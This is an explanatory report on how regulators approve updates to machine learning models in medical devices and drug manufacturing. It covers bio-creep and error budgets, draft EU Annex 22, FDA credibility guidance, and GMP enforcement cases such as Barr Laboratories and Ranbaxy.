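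Statisticians call this bio-creep. They first described it in drug trials that aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the standard can gradually fall. Feng, Emerson and Simon thought the danger was greater for software, because a company can propose an update every month. Not every update aims to help patients, either. Companies have changed drugs and devices to extend patents or to make comparisons harder for competitors.

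The team simulated several approval policies for a model that sorts patients into two groups. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one of them rose. In one scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measures switching each time. Each proposal looked acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive proposals lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another scenario, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. The table gives averages over 50 simulations.

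| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: updates approved | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | All | No better than guessing | 98 | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
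| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first scenario and led to a loss of about seven points. Comparing with the original model throughout prevented this. But in the second scenario, the early updates were so much better than the original that later ones could be far worse than their predecessors and still pass. Only the last policy did well in both scenarios.

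FDA's advice to compare each version with both the original and the previous one avoids the worst of both problems, but it can still miss a gradual decline. A model could start at 80%, improve to 90%, and then lose two points in each of five updates. Every update would be within two points of the version before it and no worse than the original, yet patients would lose the whole improvement. A manufacturer can prevent this by also comparing each update with the best version so far, or with every approved version, as Feng and colleagues did. FDA allows these extra comparisons but doesn't specifically recommend them.

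When another company uses the device as a benchmark, the law fixes which version it must use. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version that FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the benchmark only after FDA clears it in a later submission, which means someone at the agency has reviewed it.

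### Budgeting for mistakes

Even with a fixed reference, repeated testing will eventually approve a bad version by luck. The vial factory's test with 299 cracked vials has a 5% chance of passing a camera that misses 1% of cracks. If the factory trains 20 such versions and tests each on fresh vials, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The factory would then install a bad version with a test report that looks good.

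The factory can keep the total chance of a wrong approval below 5% over 20 attempts by allowing each test only a 0.25% chance of passing a bad camera. To pass, a camera must then catch every crack in a set of about 600 cracked vials, twice as many as before. The extra testing is modest, but the factory has to set the number of attempts beforehand and count failed attempts toward it.

The last policy in the simulations works on the same principle but has a renewable budget. It is meant to keep the average number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds to no more than 0.2. Each new proposal uses up part of the budget, which becomes available again once the proposal leaves the window. The policy compares the proposal with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first comparison the proposal fails. All the comparisons use data collected after the model was proposed, so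 the developer can't have trained on them.

A variant also enlarges the budget whenever a version proves clearly better than the last benchmark. Approval alone doesn't enlarge it, because a company could then keep adding to its budget by switching back and forth between two nearly identical models.

Stricter testing delays good updates, so a hospital that waits for proof uses a worse model in the meantime. In a scenario where the developer kept retraining on more data, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92% for approving everything and 82.5% for the strict policy. Feng and colleagues concluded that error budgets greatly reduce bio-creep without sacrificing much ability to approve good updates. That is fair when error budgets are compared with the other policies that test updates, but the delay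 can do harm when early versions are weak.

The budget also relies on stable conditions. In the researchers' last experiment, the proposals were worse than the current model on average, but performance rose and fell over time, so some looked better for a while. The strict policy approved some of these and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the original model. The researchers advise checking that the ranking of models stays roughly constant before using such a policy. They also say their error-budget policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

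*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier budgets guarantee their error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, and looks for approval policies that still limit errors when the distribution shifts. This matters for any long-lived plan because drift is one of the main reasons to retrain a model.

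### Which kinds of adaptation a plan can cover

The lamp beside the inspection camera doesn't need a change plan, because adjusting its current is part of the process the factory validated. A frozen model needs a plan only if its maker intends to replace it. Change plans work best for periodically updated models with a narrow task, known correct answers and a supply of new test cases. The developer can run the agreed test on each new version, compare the results with those of several earlier versions, and keep the old version if the new one fails.

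FDA leaves room for continuous learning. It says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. If a system has few adjustable numbers, it is practical to limit the numbers themselves. A bedside monitor, for example, might adapt its alarm threshold to each patient between two fixed heart rates, and the manufacturer could test both limits and several values in between before selling the monitor. For a large neural network, the boundary has to be a level of performance instead, and the manufacturer has to measure performance again after each change.

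Testing every version can quickly become impossible. If stroke software at 200 hospitals adapts to local scans every night, it produces 73,000 versions a year, and testing each on 500 labelled scans would require 36.5 million test results. The hospitals could reuse the same scans, but then the company might gradually select versions that happen to do well on them. If doctors label new scans after seeing the software's alerts, their labels may repeat its mistakes. A plan could require the company to hold back each hospital's changes until it had enough independently labelled scans for a proper test, but the frequency of updates would then depend on how quickly doctors could label scans.

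## How drug manufacturing regulators treat machine learning models

FDA's device centre will consider medical AI that updates itself within approved limits, but European drug inspectors have been stricter about AI in factories. Draft Annex 22, which the European Commission and PIC/S opened for comment from July to October 2025, would add six pages on AI to the European GMP guide. It would allow frozen models in critical work if they pass detailed tests, and would bar continuously learning models, models with random outputs and large language models from that work. The testing rules follow closely from older validation practice. The exclusions are harder to justify, and by mid-2026 the regulators were reconsidering them.

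### Which models the draft covers

In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026), the consultant Brian Drapeau recounts that inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft annex with PIC/S, while FDA and the British regulator observed. The annex would supplement Annex 11, on computerized systems. It covers models that learned their task from data and have a "critical" use, meaning one that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The vial factory's inspection camera qualifies because a cracked vial it accepts may reach a patient.

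The PIC/S draft requires such a model to be static, meaning its parameters can't change during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Large language models are usually not deterministic because they pick each word at random from a weighted list of likely ones. The draft also excludes them and other generative AI by name. A factory could still use them for non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

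The annex does not cover the lamp beside the camera, because engineers wrote the lamp's control rule by hand. A camera that the factory retrains every quarter seems to be acceptable, because each version is static while in use, but a camera that learns from every operator's correction is not acceptable.

### Testing the camera

Before any testing, an expert in the process has to describe the model's purpose and the inputs it will receive, including rare ones. For the camera, the description covers every glass supplier, fill level and type of defect, along with harmless things that look like defects, such as air bubbles. The factory then divides the inputs into subgroups, for instance by type of defect or production line. The expert sets pass marks, which can differ between subgroups, but none may be lower than what the old process, such as human inspection, already achieved.

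Suppose the camera replaces human inspectors, and the factory tests it on 5,000 vials, 1,000 of them defective. The table is a confusion matrix, which counts a model's right and wrong decisions, with an extra column for the inspectors.

| Vials in the test | Camera rejects | Camera accepts | Camera's rejection rate | Inspectors' rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cracked | 392 | 8 | 98% | 95% |
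| 300 with a badly seated stopper | 298 | 2 | 99.3% | 98% |
| 300 with a floating particle | 240 | 60 | 80% | 85% |
| All 1,000 defective vials | 930 | 70 | 93% | 92.9% |
| 4,000 good | 40 | 3,960 | 1% | 2% |

The camera fails because it misses more particles than the inspectors do, even though it catches slightly more defects overall and wrongly rejects half as many good vials.

The test doesn't quite show that the camera matches the inspectors on stoppers. PIC/S asks for enough test data in each subgroup for "adequate statistical confidence" but doesn't set a level. At 95% confidence, the camera catches at least 96.4% of cracked vials, which is better than the inspectors' rate. For stopper defects, the lower bound is 97.9%, just below the inspectors' 98%. With the same two misses, the factory would have needed to test 313 vials instead of 300 to reach 98%.

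The factory also needs data on its inspectors' rates. Drapeau thinks most organizations have never measured the error rate of the human work they are automating. The factory could have its inspectors check the same 5,000 vials and compare their results directly with the model's.

PIC/S gives accuracy and precision as examples of suitable measures, but both depend on the share of test vials that are defective. Here 930 of the 970 rejected vials were defective, a precision of 96%. If only one vial in 1,000 is defective in production, the camera will reject about 930 defective vials and 9,990 good ones in every million, and its precision will be below 9%. At that defect rate, a camera that accepted every vial would be 99.9% accurate. It is safer to base pass marks on the share of each defect type that the camera rejects and the share of good vials that it accepts.

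Several rules keep the test data away from the people who build the model. Those people must never have had access to test photographs drawn from the same pool as the training photographs. The factory must log every access to the test data, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how often it uses the data for testing. In a firm too small to separate its staff, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The rules also cover physical objects, so a new photograph of a vial used in training generally doesn't count as a new test case, because the network might recognize the vial's scratches.

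These precautions matter more for a neural network than for a filling machine, because a network can memorize its examples. If the engineers retrained the camera's network on the 60 particles it missed, they would need new vials for the next test.

### Explanations, doubtful cases and human review

For critical uses, PIC/S also wants the factory to record which features of an image led to each decision, and to review them before approving the test results. One of the methods it names, SHAP, estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's score. If a network was trained on cracked samples that also had tool scratches, SHAP could show that it had learned to detect the scratches. Suppose the network gives a defect score of 0.1 with both marks hidden, 0.3 with only the crack visible, 0.6 with only the scratch visible, and 0.9 with both. The crack adds 0.2 if it is revealed first and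 0.3 if it is revealed second, for an average of 0.25. The scratch adds 0.5 or 0.6, for an average of 0.55. The network therefore relies mostly on the scratch and may miss cracks in samples without scratches.

If all the cracked vials in the test photographs were also scratched, the test could not have shown whether the model was detecting cracks or scratches. A heat map of the image is less useful when a crack and a scratch overlap, since it would highlight the same area either way.

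A model may also return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Suppose the camera rejects vials that score above 0.5, accepts those below 0.2, and sends the rest to an inspector. If 45 of the 60 missed particles scored between 0.2 and 0.5, and inspectors caught 85% of those, the combined system would catch about 93% of particles. Vials in this middle range may also be hard for people to judge. Even if inspectors caught only half of the 45 particles, the combined rate would be nearly 88%, above the pass mark. The system would still miss the other 15 particles because they scored below 0.2. If 3% of good vials also scored in the middle range, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 vials in every million. The factory would have to choose the range using other photographs and then test the combined system on new vials.

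Human review can also replace some testing. If a factory tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must train and monitor that person as it would for any manual process. Someone may have to check every output.

Such checks can miss a consistent error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of departures from procedure. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months of results showed that the tool had never rated an event at one site as high-risk, although some should have been. Its training data came from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The tool gave low scores when it didn't find words such as "sterile". The client now requires a formal change and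 an assessment before using the tool at a new site.

PIC/S's rules for routine operation would cover this case too. The factory has to monitor the model's performance and whether its inputs still resemble those it was meant for. Any change to the model, the process or the objects the model examines goes through change control. A new supplier's tinted glass would count as a change, and the factory would need to fully justify any decision not to retest the camera.

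### The industry's objections

The draft drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reports from an industry conference that many commenters opposed categorical bans on particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on how critical the use is and what controls surround it.

ISPE (2025) asked the regulators to allow continuously learning, probabilistic and large language models in critical work if the manufacturer evaluates them rigorously and justifies their use. It also objected to sorting all uses into critical and non-critical, since risk comes in degrees and the draft never defines a "direct" impact. This objection is fair, because much depends on what "direct" means. ISPE was less convincing when it asked that the draft state the principle of independent test data but not describe how to achieve it, because test data is easily leaked and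 the leak is hard to detect afterwards. ISPE's proposed wording did keep the access controls.

EMA responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. In its announcement of the workshop, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how to validate adaptive models, how safeguards could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether any critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned the session on adaptive and probabilistic models to EFPIA, the federation of European drug makers. Martin Heitmann, who co-led the GAMP guide on AI, was to present on validation for ISPE.

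Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, explained in an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafting group had to decide whether to stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider how they affect products and patients, and how to reduce the risks. Drapeau doubts that EMA would have held such a workshop without some intention of changing its position, though he presents this as his own reading.

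EMA said in February that it expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. According to Drapeau's description of their work plan, EMA's inspectors aim to give the text to the European Commission in the last quarter, so publication could come later. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November.

### FDA's credibility framework

FDA raised the same problem in a 2023 discussion paper on AI in drug manufacturing, where it warned that continuously learning systems could be difficult to assess and oversee. It has not proposed to exclude them. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, describes how to establish a model's "credibility", meaning justified trust in its performance for one particular use. FDA divides the work into seven steps:

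1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define its context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, with more evidence for higher risks.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

Model risk combines the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision. In FDA's example, an AI system photographs every vial of an injectable drug to check the fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

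That rating looks too low for scattered faults. A sample will reveal a pump that underfills the whole batch, but if only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the laboratory measures 20, it has a 98% chance of finding none. The AI system may be the only effective check on those vials, and its influence is high.

If a model is inadequate, the manufacturer can add other evidence, test more rigorously, train it on more data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or limit or abandon its use. This approach is more flexible than a ban but has fewer fixed requirements. FDA sets no minimum performance standard, whereas the European rule requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces.

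FDA also discusses "self-evolving" models, which adapt without human intervention. It expects manufacturers to anticipate and evaluate the changes a model makes to itself, and to report those that affect performance where the regulations require it. Manufacturers can propose in advance which parts of a model to treat as established conditions and how to manage changes to them, much as device makers do with change control plans. A camera that changed after every correction would need so many evaluations that it might be nearly as impractical in the United States as in Europe. The U.S. and European approaches differ more for models that adapt slightly or rarely.

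The guidance was still a draft when Drapeau wrote about it in August 2026. By then, FDA had lost its chief AI officer and its commissioner, who had promoted AI within the agency. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre's contact for the draft, said it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI work.

EMA and FDA published joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the ten principles include human-centred design, risk-based assessment and data governance. RAPS notes that they resemble earlier principles for medical devices. They are general enough that both agencies can accept them and still disagree about how to regulate a camera that learns. The agencies are also working on a shared glossary, although FDA (2026) has since begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super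 intelligence" under a presidential order.

### Do the exclusions follow from validation?

In the draft, PIC/S gives no reasons for its exclusions. One reason to exclude a large network that learns continuously is that the factory's validation evidence may no longer apply once the network has changed.

Drug regulators already accept processes that adjust themselves when the rule is fixed, the range is limited and a reliable measurement shows the result. Suppose a model estimates the drug content of tablets, and every hour software compares the estimate with a laboratory result and corrects one number, the model's bias, by up to 1 point in either direction. An inspector could read the draft as barring this model because it adapts to new data. Yet engineers could test it at both limits, and it might be safer than a frozen model whose bias kept growing. The exclusion is therefore too broad.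 A rule based on how much a model can change, and how soon someone would detect a bad change, would admit this model and still exclude the camera that learns from a tired night shift.

The case against probabilistic models is weaker, because determinism and predictability are different properties. The frozen camera is deterministic, but its engineers can't predict what it will do with a crack under an unusual reflection. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will almost certainly be between 48% and 52%. Validation usually requires predicting overall rates like this rather than individual results. Drapeau points out that drug makers routinely validate biological tests whose results vary. Even the camera's determinism is of limited value, because two photographs of the same vial are never quite identical, so a borderline vial may pass once and fail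 the next time.

A developer can often make a language model deterministic by always taking its most likely next word, or by fixing the random numbers it uses. This makes its answers repeatable but not more correct. Random errors can be easier to reduce than repeatable ones. If a model judges a vial correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five runs is right about 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help a deterministic model, because it gives the same answer on every run.

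Determinism makes testing and investigation easier because engineers can reproduce a failure exactly and need to run each test case only once. Angell and colleagues found that a probabilistic model may give a bad answer only after many samples, so one good answer shows little. Regulators therefore have a reason to require more testing of these models, with the factory running each case many times.

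Drapeau identifies better grounds for caution about large language models:

- A factory can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that its test cases weren't in there.
- A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, which may not describe how it reached the answer.
- The probability that it assigns to its words doesn't measure whether they are true.
- A supplier that hosts the model may change it without the factory noticing.

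The first problem is partly solvable, because PIC/S accepts test data collected after training ends. Reports that the factory wrote last month can't have been in the training data of a model that the supplier finished last year, though very similar ones might have been. The fourth undermines change control, but a factory can avoid it by running a downloaded model on its own computers. The other two are harder to fix and would rule out many critical uses for now. None of the four depends on whether the output is random.

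Drapeau proposes qualifying a person and a specific version of a system together for one task, and repeating the qualification when any of the three changes. He compares this to the trial runs that test staff and process together by having operators fill vials with nutrient broth instead of the drug. He admits that people tend to trust automated output too much and may miss its errors. A factory could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting invented references and altered facts among the model's outputs, just as it tests its camera with vials known to be cracked.

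## Inspection, enforcement and the evidence that validation works

Inspectors will have to check that factories follow the final Annex 22, whatever it permits. A drug maker writes its own validation reports and earns money only if they are favorable. Outsiders can rely on these reports because inspectors can read the underlying records, and a court can stop sales if those records are poor. There is good evidence that this system changes what manufacturers do, but much weaker evidence about how many patients it has protected. AI developers have begun to let in outside evaluators, but they cannot stop a release.

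### From the quality unit to the courtroom

The law treats any drug made outside GMP as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, even if every tablet tests well. This lets FDA rely on what an inspector can see, such as a missing record or an unvalidated process, without proving a defect. It also means that many legally adulterated drugs are probably fine. FDA usually advises patients to keep taking medicines from a firm that has violated GMP, because stopping treatment could be more dangerous.

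The first check is inside the factory. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives one department the authority to approve or reject materials, containers, labels and finished drugs, as well as any procedure or specification that affects quality. The unit also reviews production records and makes sure someone has fully investigated any errors. Its authority extends to drugs that another company makes under contract. If the vial factory's production manager wants to ship a doubtful batch, the quality unit can refuse. The law doesn't rely on the unit alone, because its staff work for the same company.

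A drug company must have its records on prescription drugs readily available for FDA's inspectors. After a general inspection, the inspectors leave a Form 483, which lists the more serious violations they saw. If the company doesn't correct the problems, FDA can send a warning letter, a formal notice that it considers the violations significant. It can also withhold approvals and block imports. FDA can't force a company to recall a drug, but companies usually agree to do so. If one refuses, the agency can warn the public and ask a court to seize the product. It can also seek an injunction, a court order to stop the violations, or bring criminal charges.

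*God, Motherhood and the Flag* (Junod, 2004) collects the memories of officials who first used these powers. One of them, Arthur Beebe, helped develop the first case in which a court granted an injunction solely for GMP violations. The company made over 160 drugs and couldn't distribute them again until it showed that it was following the rules. FDA also ran an Intensified Drug Inspection Program, which kept inspectors in some plants for nearly a year. They were to bring each plant into compliance or put it out of business. Gerald Vince, who coordinated the program, thought it was probably right but "a bit overdone", because inspectors spent too long at firms that were already acceptable. The Abbott outbreak showed that a long stay didn't guarantee that inspectors would find the important problem.

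### Retesting and averaging at Barr Laboratories

Barr Laboratories made 60 drug products at plants in New Jersey and New York. In 1989 and again in 1991, FDA inspectors criticised it for unvalidated processes and missing investigations. In February 1992 they listed 122 criticisms, many repeated from earlier inspections. Barr sued in April over what it called ad hoc regulation, and the government sued Barr in June. Judge Alfred Wolin, who compared the parties to "a humorless warden and his uncooperative prisoner", ruled on the two cases in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1993).

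FDA and Barr disagreed about what a failed test means. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled amount, and a sample tests at 89%. The chemist may have made a mistake, a worker may have weighed out the wrong amount, or the process may be unsound. FDA wanted to count every such result as a batch failure unless the company could invalidate it. Barr counted only results that further testing confirmed. Wolin thought FDA's position extreme, since one bad result in a million would fail a batch. But he ruled that before a company tests again, the analyst and a supervisor must check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and write down what they find.

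When Barr's inquiry was inconclusive, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests and the average of all three results passed, Barr released the batch. For example, a failing result of 89 and two passing retests of 91 average 90.3, so that batch would have gone on sale.

Wolin rejected this procedure, and a calculation supports him. If a batch is exactly at the limit, each test has an even chance of passing, so two retests will both pass one time in four, and seven will all pass one time in 128. Drawing on an FDA inspector's testimony, Wolin wrote that three passes in four tests, or five in six, couldn't overcome a failing result, but seven in eight possibly could. He set no fixed number, because the right amount of retesting depends on the history of the product and the batch, but the company must decide beforehand when testing will stop.

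If the average failed, Barr took a new sample from the batch. Wolin allowed this only where the official test provides for it or where evidence shows that the first sample was unrepresentative. Otherwise a company could keep sampling until a sample passed by chance. A bad batch with a one-in-five chance of passing each test has an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Averages and retests are even less informative when the tablets differ from one another. In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets contained 64.8% of the labelled codeine, below the outer limit of 75%. Barr tested 50 more tablets, found them all acceptable and released the batch, but Wolin ordered a recall. Fifty good tablets rule out only defect rates above about 6% by the zero-failure calculation, and Barr had already found a defective one.

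The same habits had weakened Barr's validation. Barr relied on retrospective studies, which use the records of past batches instead of new qualification runs. For years it had left out failing results if a retest passed, and it didn't explain gaps in the series of batches. Its statistician drew control charts from each batch's average without reviewing the individual results. Wolin considered five batches too few for a retrospective study and recommended 20 to 30, but he refused to set a minimum. He also rejected the defence that FDA had approved Barr's procedures in its drug applications, because full-scale production can reveal problems that a small batch didn't.

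The government had to show violations and a danger that they would recur, but not that any of these drugs had hurt a patient. Wolin ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had completed new validation studies. Barr could keep selling 15 others while their studies were under way if it tested them properly. It also had to recall at least 12 batches. Wolin refused to shut the company down because it had already rebuilt much of its plant and rewritten its procedures, but he noted that the threat of the lawsuit had prompted these improvements.

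The trade publication Pink Sheet reported, in *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, that FDA added parts of the ruling to its guide for inspecting laboratories. In Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*, the former FDA compliance official Joel Davis warned that rigid enforcement could lead companies to drop optional tests so that inspectors couldn't misinterpret the results. This is a serious objection, because a company that skips a test has no failing result to explain. Wolin's version of the rule reduces this incentive by letting a company keep a batch after a failed test, but doesn't remove it, because the company must do an investigation that it could have avoided by not testing.

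### False records at Ranbaxy

Barr had real test results and explained the bad ones away. Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian maker of generic drugs, submitted false ones.

Stability tests show how long a drug stays good. If a tablet loses one percentage point of potency every three months, tests at three, six and nine months should give about 99%, 98% and 97%, and the manufacturer can calculate that potency will reach 90% after 30 months. If the laboratory runs all three tests on the same day, the results will be nearly equal, and the drug will appear not to lose potency.

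According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary admitted that laboratory staff had run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when the tests should have been months apart. The subsidiary had given the FDA false test dates in its annual reports for certain antibiotics. Samples had also been stored for unknown periods in a refrigerator, where drugs generally keep better than on a pharmacy shelf. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* adds that the company had backdated tests and submitted data for which no samples existed.

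Ranbaxy's own consultants had told it about GMP violations in 2003 and 2005. The company had known since January 2003 that a batch of its acne drug Sotret had failed a test of how well it dissolved, yet it kept distributing that batch for another 13 months. FDA's inspectors found incomplete test records at one Indian plant in 2006 and at another in 2006 and 2008. Eban (2013), in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, recounts what followed. In 2008 FDA barred 30 drugs from the two plants and stopped reviewing new applications from one of them until Ranbaxy could prove it was being truthful. In January 2012 the company agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree required Ranbaxy to hire outside auditors, withdraw any application that contained false data, and set up a separate office for data reliability.

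On 13 May 2013 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for false statements. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) called the agreement the largest drug safety settlement to date with a generic manufacturer. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive who had filed a whistleblower suit, received about $48.6 million. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) notes the company's reply that the conduct was several years old and that its current management had cooperated fully.

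The government didn't claim that the drugs had harmed anyone, according to CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*. This shows that the adulteration rule can be enforced without a claim of harm, but it isn't evidence that the drugs were safe. Without honest stability tests, a patient who took a weakened antibiotic and stayed ill would have had no reason to suspect the tablet.

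Enforcement was also slow. Nine years passed between the consultants' first warning and the consent decree. In November 2011, with the import ban still in force, FDA let Ranbaxy go ahead with the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. A year later the company recalled 41 lots because they contained glass particles.

### Did fewer patients come to harm?

The best-known evidence of benefit is a 1997 note for CDC, in which the former investigators of the Abbott outbreak wrote that the United States had had no large nationwide outbreak from infusions contaminated in the factory since the reforms that followed Abbott. But those reforms included more infection surveillance in hospitals, new guidelines on intravenous treatment, better training and stricter tests for contamination, and the note doesn't mention process validation by name. Such outbreaks were also rare before the reforms.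 If they had continued at an average of one every 25 years, the chance of seeing none between 1971 and 1997 would still have been about 35%.

A later outbreak allows a rough comparison with a producer mostly outside the system. In September 2012 CDC began investigating fungal infections in patients who had received contaminated steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center. Compounding pharmacies mix drugs to suit individual patients, but some had begun to make large quantities and ship them across state lines. *Notes from the Field*, by McCotter, Smith and colleagues, reports 753 cases, and FiercePharma's *Owners, employees of compounder NECC indicted over lethal meningitis outbreak* reports 64 deaths. Prosecutors alleged that the company had often cut short the autoclaving of its drugs, neglected sterility testing and falsified records.

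Until 2013, FDA inspected such pharmacies only after a complaint or an injury. GAO's *Drug Compounding* (2013) explains that states regulated pharmacies, and that two conflicting court decisions had given FDA different powers in different parts of the country. Between 2002 and 2012, FDA had to obtain 11 warrants to enter facilities that challenged its authority. When it finally inspected the compounders that worried it most, it found more sterility problems, which led to recalls. In November 2013, Congress clarified FDA's authority and created a voluntary category for large sterile compounders, called "outsourcing facilities", which FDA inspects.

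The outbreak suggests that inspection matters, because the alleged faults are ones that GMP inspectors look for. Failed sterilization had killed patients at Devonport 40 years earlier. But if the allegations are right, the pharmacy's staff knew what they should have done and lied about it, so the absence of validation wasn't the only cause. Ranbaxy also falsified records, even though it was subject to full GMP. A fair comparison would need contamination rates per dose, over the same years, for pharmacies like this one and for manufacturers under full GMP.

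A fall in recalls could mean either cleaner products or less searching for defects, so recall counts don't establish whether validation works. Recalls of compounded drugs followed FDA's 2013 inspections because the agency had started looking for problems.

Process capability is a more direct measure, and the Barr case gives some evidence of it. The government calculated failure rates of 2% to 44% for 31 of Barr's products. If each rate reflected a single property centred between its limits, Cpk would be poor, ranging from about 0.78 down to 0.26. These figures make the processes look worse than they were, because the government counted test results that may have been laboratory errors. Still, validation had been required for 14 years by then, and FDA had approved the products. The same figures from after Barr had completed the studies that Wolin ordered would help measure what validation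 achieved.

So the two court cases support only the narrower claim that inspectors can find processes with poor evidence behind them and that a credible threat of losing sales makes a company improve. Patients probably benefit, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

### What strict validation costs

Rules that keep a manufacturing process from getting worse can also prevent improvements to it. Suppose the vial factory could buy a pump that underfills fewer vials. It would have to test the pump, perhaps file a supplement and wait, and on a cheap drug the savings might never cover the cost. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Pharma’s Past Serves as Prologue to Its Future* (2017) reports that some companies put off buying new equipment because of low returns or worries about a costly approval process for changes. The resulting quality problems led to drug shortages, particularly of cheap injectables.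 The article doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of low prices, and a factory with thin margins might have kept its old pump even without the rules.

Enforcement can interrupt supply too. Barr had suspended 115 products before the government sued, and then had to stop distributing 24 more.

FDA accepted part of this criticism. In August 2002 it announced an overhaul of its approach to GMP, which Junod describes as an attempt to bring in risk management, encourage modern manufacturing technology and apply the rules more consistently. Two years later, in its guidance on process analytical technology, FDA acknowledged that many procedures had become frozen. Inconsistency was an old complaint. Beebe, a former inspector, said that too many drug inspectors "think they're God" and insist on their own reading of the rules.

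Some of what companies spend on validation achieves very little. Drawing on 35 years in biological drug manufacturing, Witcher (2020) argues in *A Functional History Of Process Validation, Part 1* that most of the industry seems to validate to satisfy regulators. Some companies add validation after developing the process, which takes time and money but comes too late to improve the design. Witcher thinks qualification runs mostly test whether the organization can operate the process. He also found periodic retesting a poor safeguard, because after even a small failure nobody could tell when the problem had started or which batches it had affected. This is one practitioner's experience, but it fits FDA's move to continuous monitoring in 2011. Computer Software Assurance responds to the same complaint about paperwork.

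There is still a good case for strict records. After the Abbott outbreak, injured patients who sued had to prove that a particular lot was contaminated and that they had received fluid from it. According to the former investigators' note for CDC, hospitals had seldom written down the lot numbers, and few of the patients won. The government also accused Barr of recording test data on scrap paper. A chemist can throw away a scrap with a bad result on it without leaving a gap in the record, as removing a page from a numbered notebook would.

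Records also make data harder to fake. To fake a nine-month stability test convincingly, a laboratory needs a sample in the storage log, an instrument file with the right date and a notebook entry that agrees with both. Investigators could tell that some of Ranbaxy's data were false because there were no matching samples. Enforcement also benefits honest competitors. Richard Williams, who left FDA to work for a drug company, told the agency's historians that he favoured strict enforcement because his company was already trying to comply strictly.

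These examples all concern records of what people did and measured. They don't justify the functional specifications that laboratories wrote for software they had bought, or the formal change request for a toner cartridge. In inspections from fiscal years 2012 to 2016, FDA's leading findings included missing written procedures and poor investigation of discrepancies between batches. A missing procedure may be only a gap in the paperwork, but Barr's history suggests that uninvestigated discrepancies often come from real faults.

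### Who can inspect an AI developer

By early December 2026, AI companies faced parts of this system. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI named four outside groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group will work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

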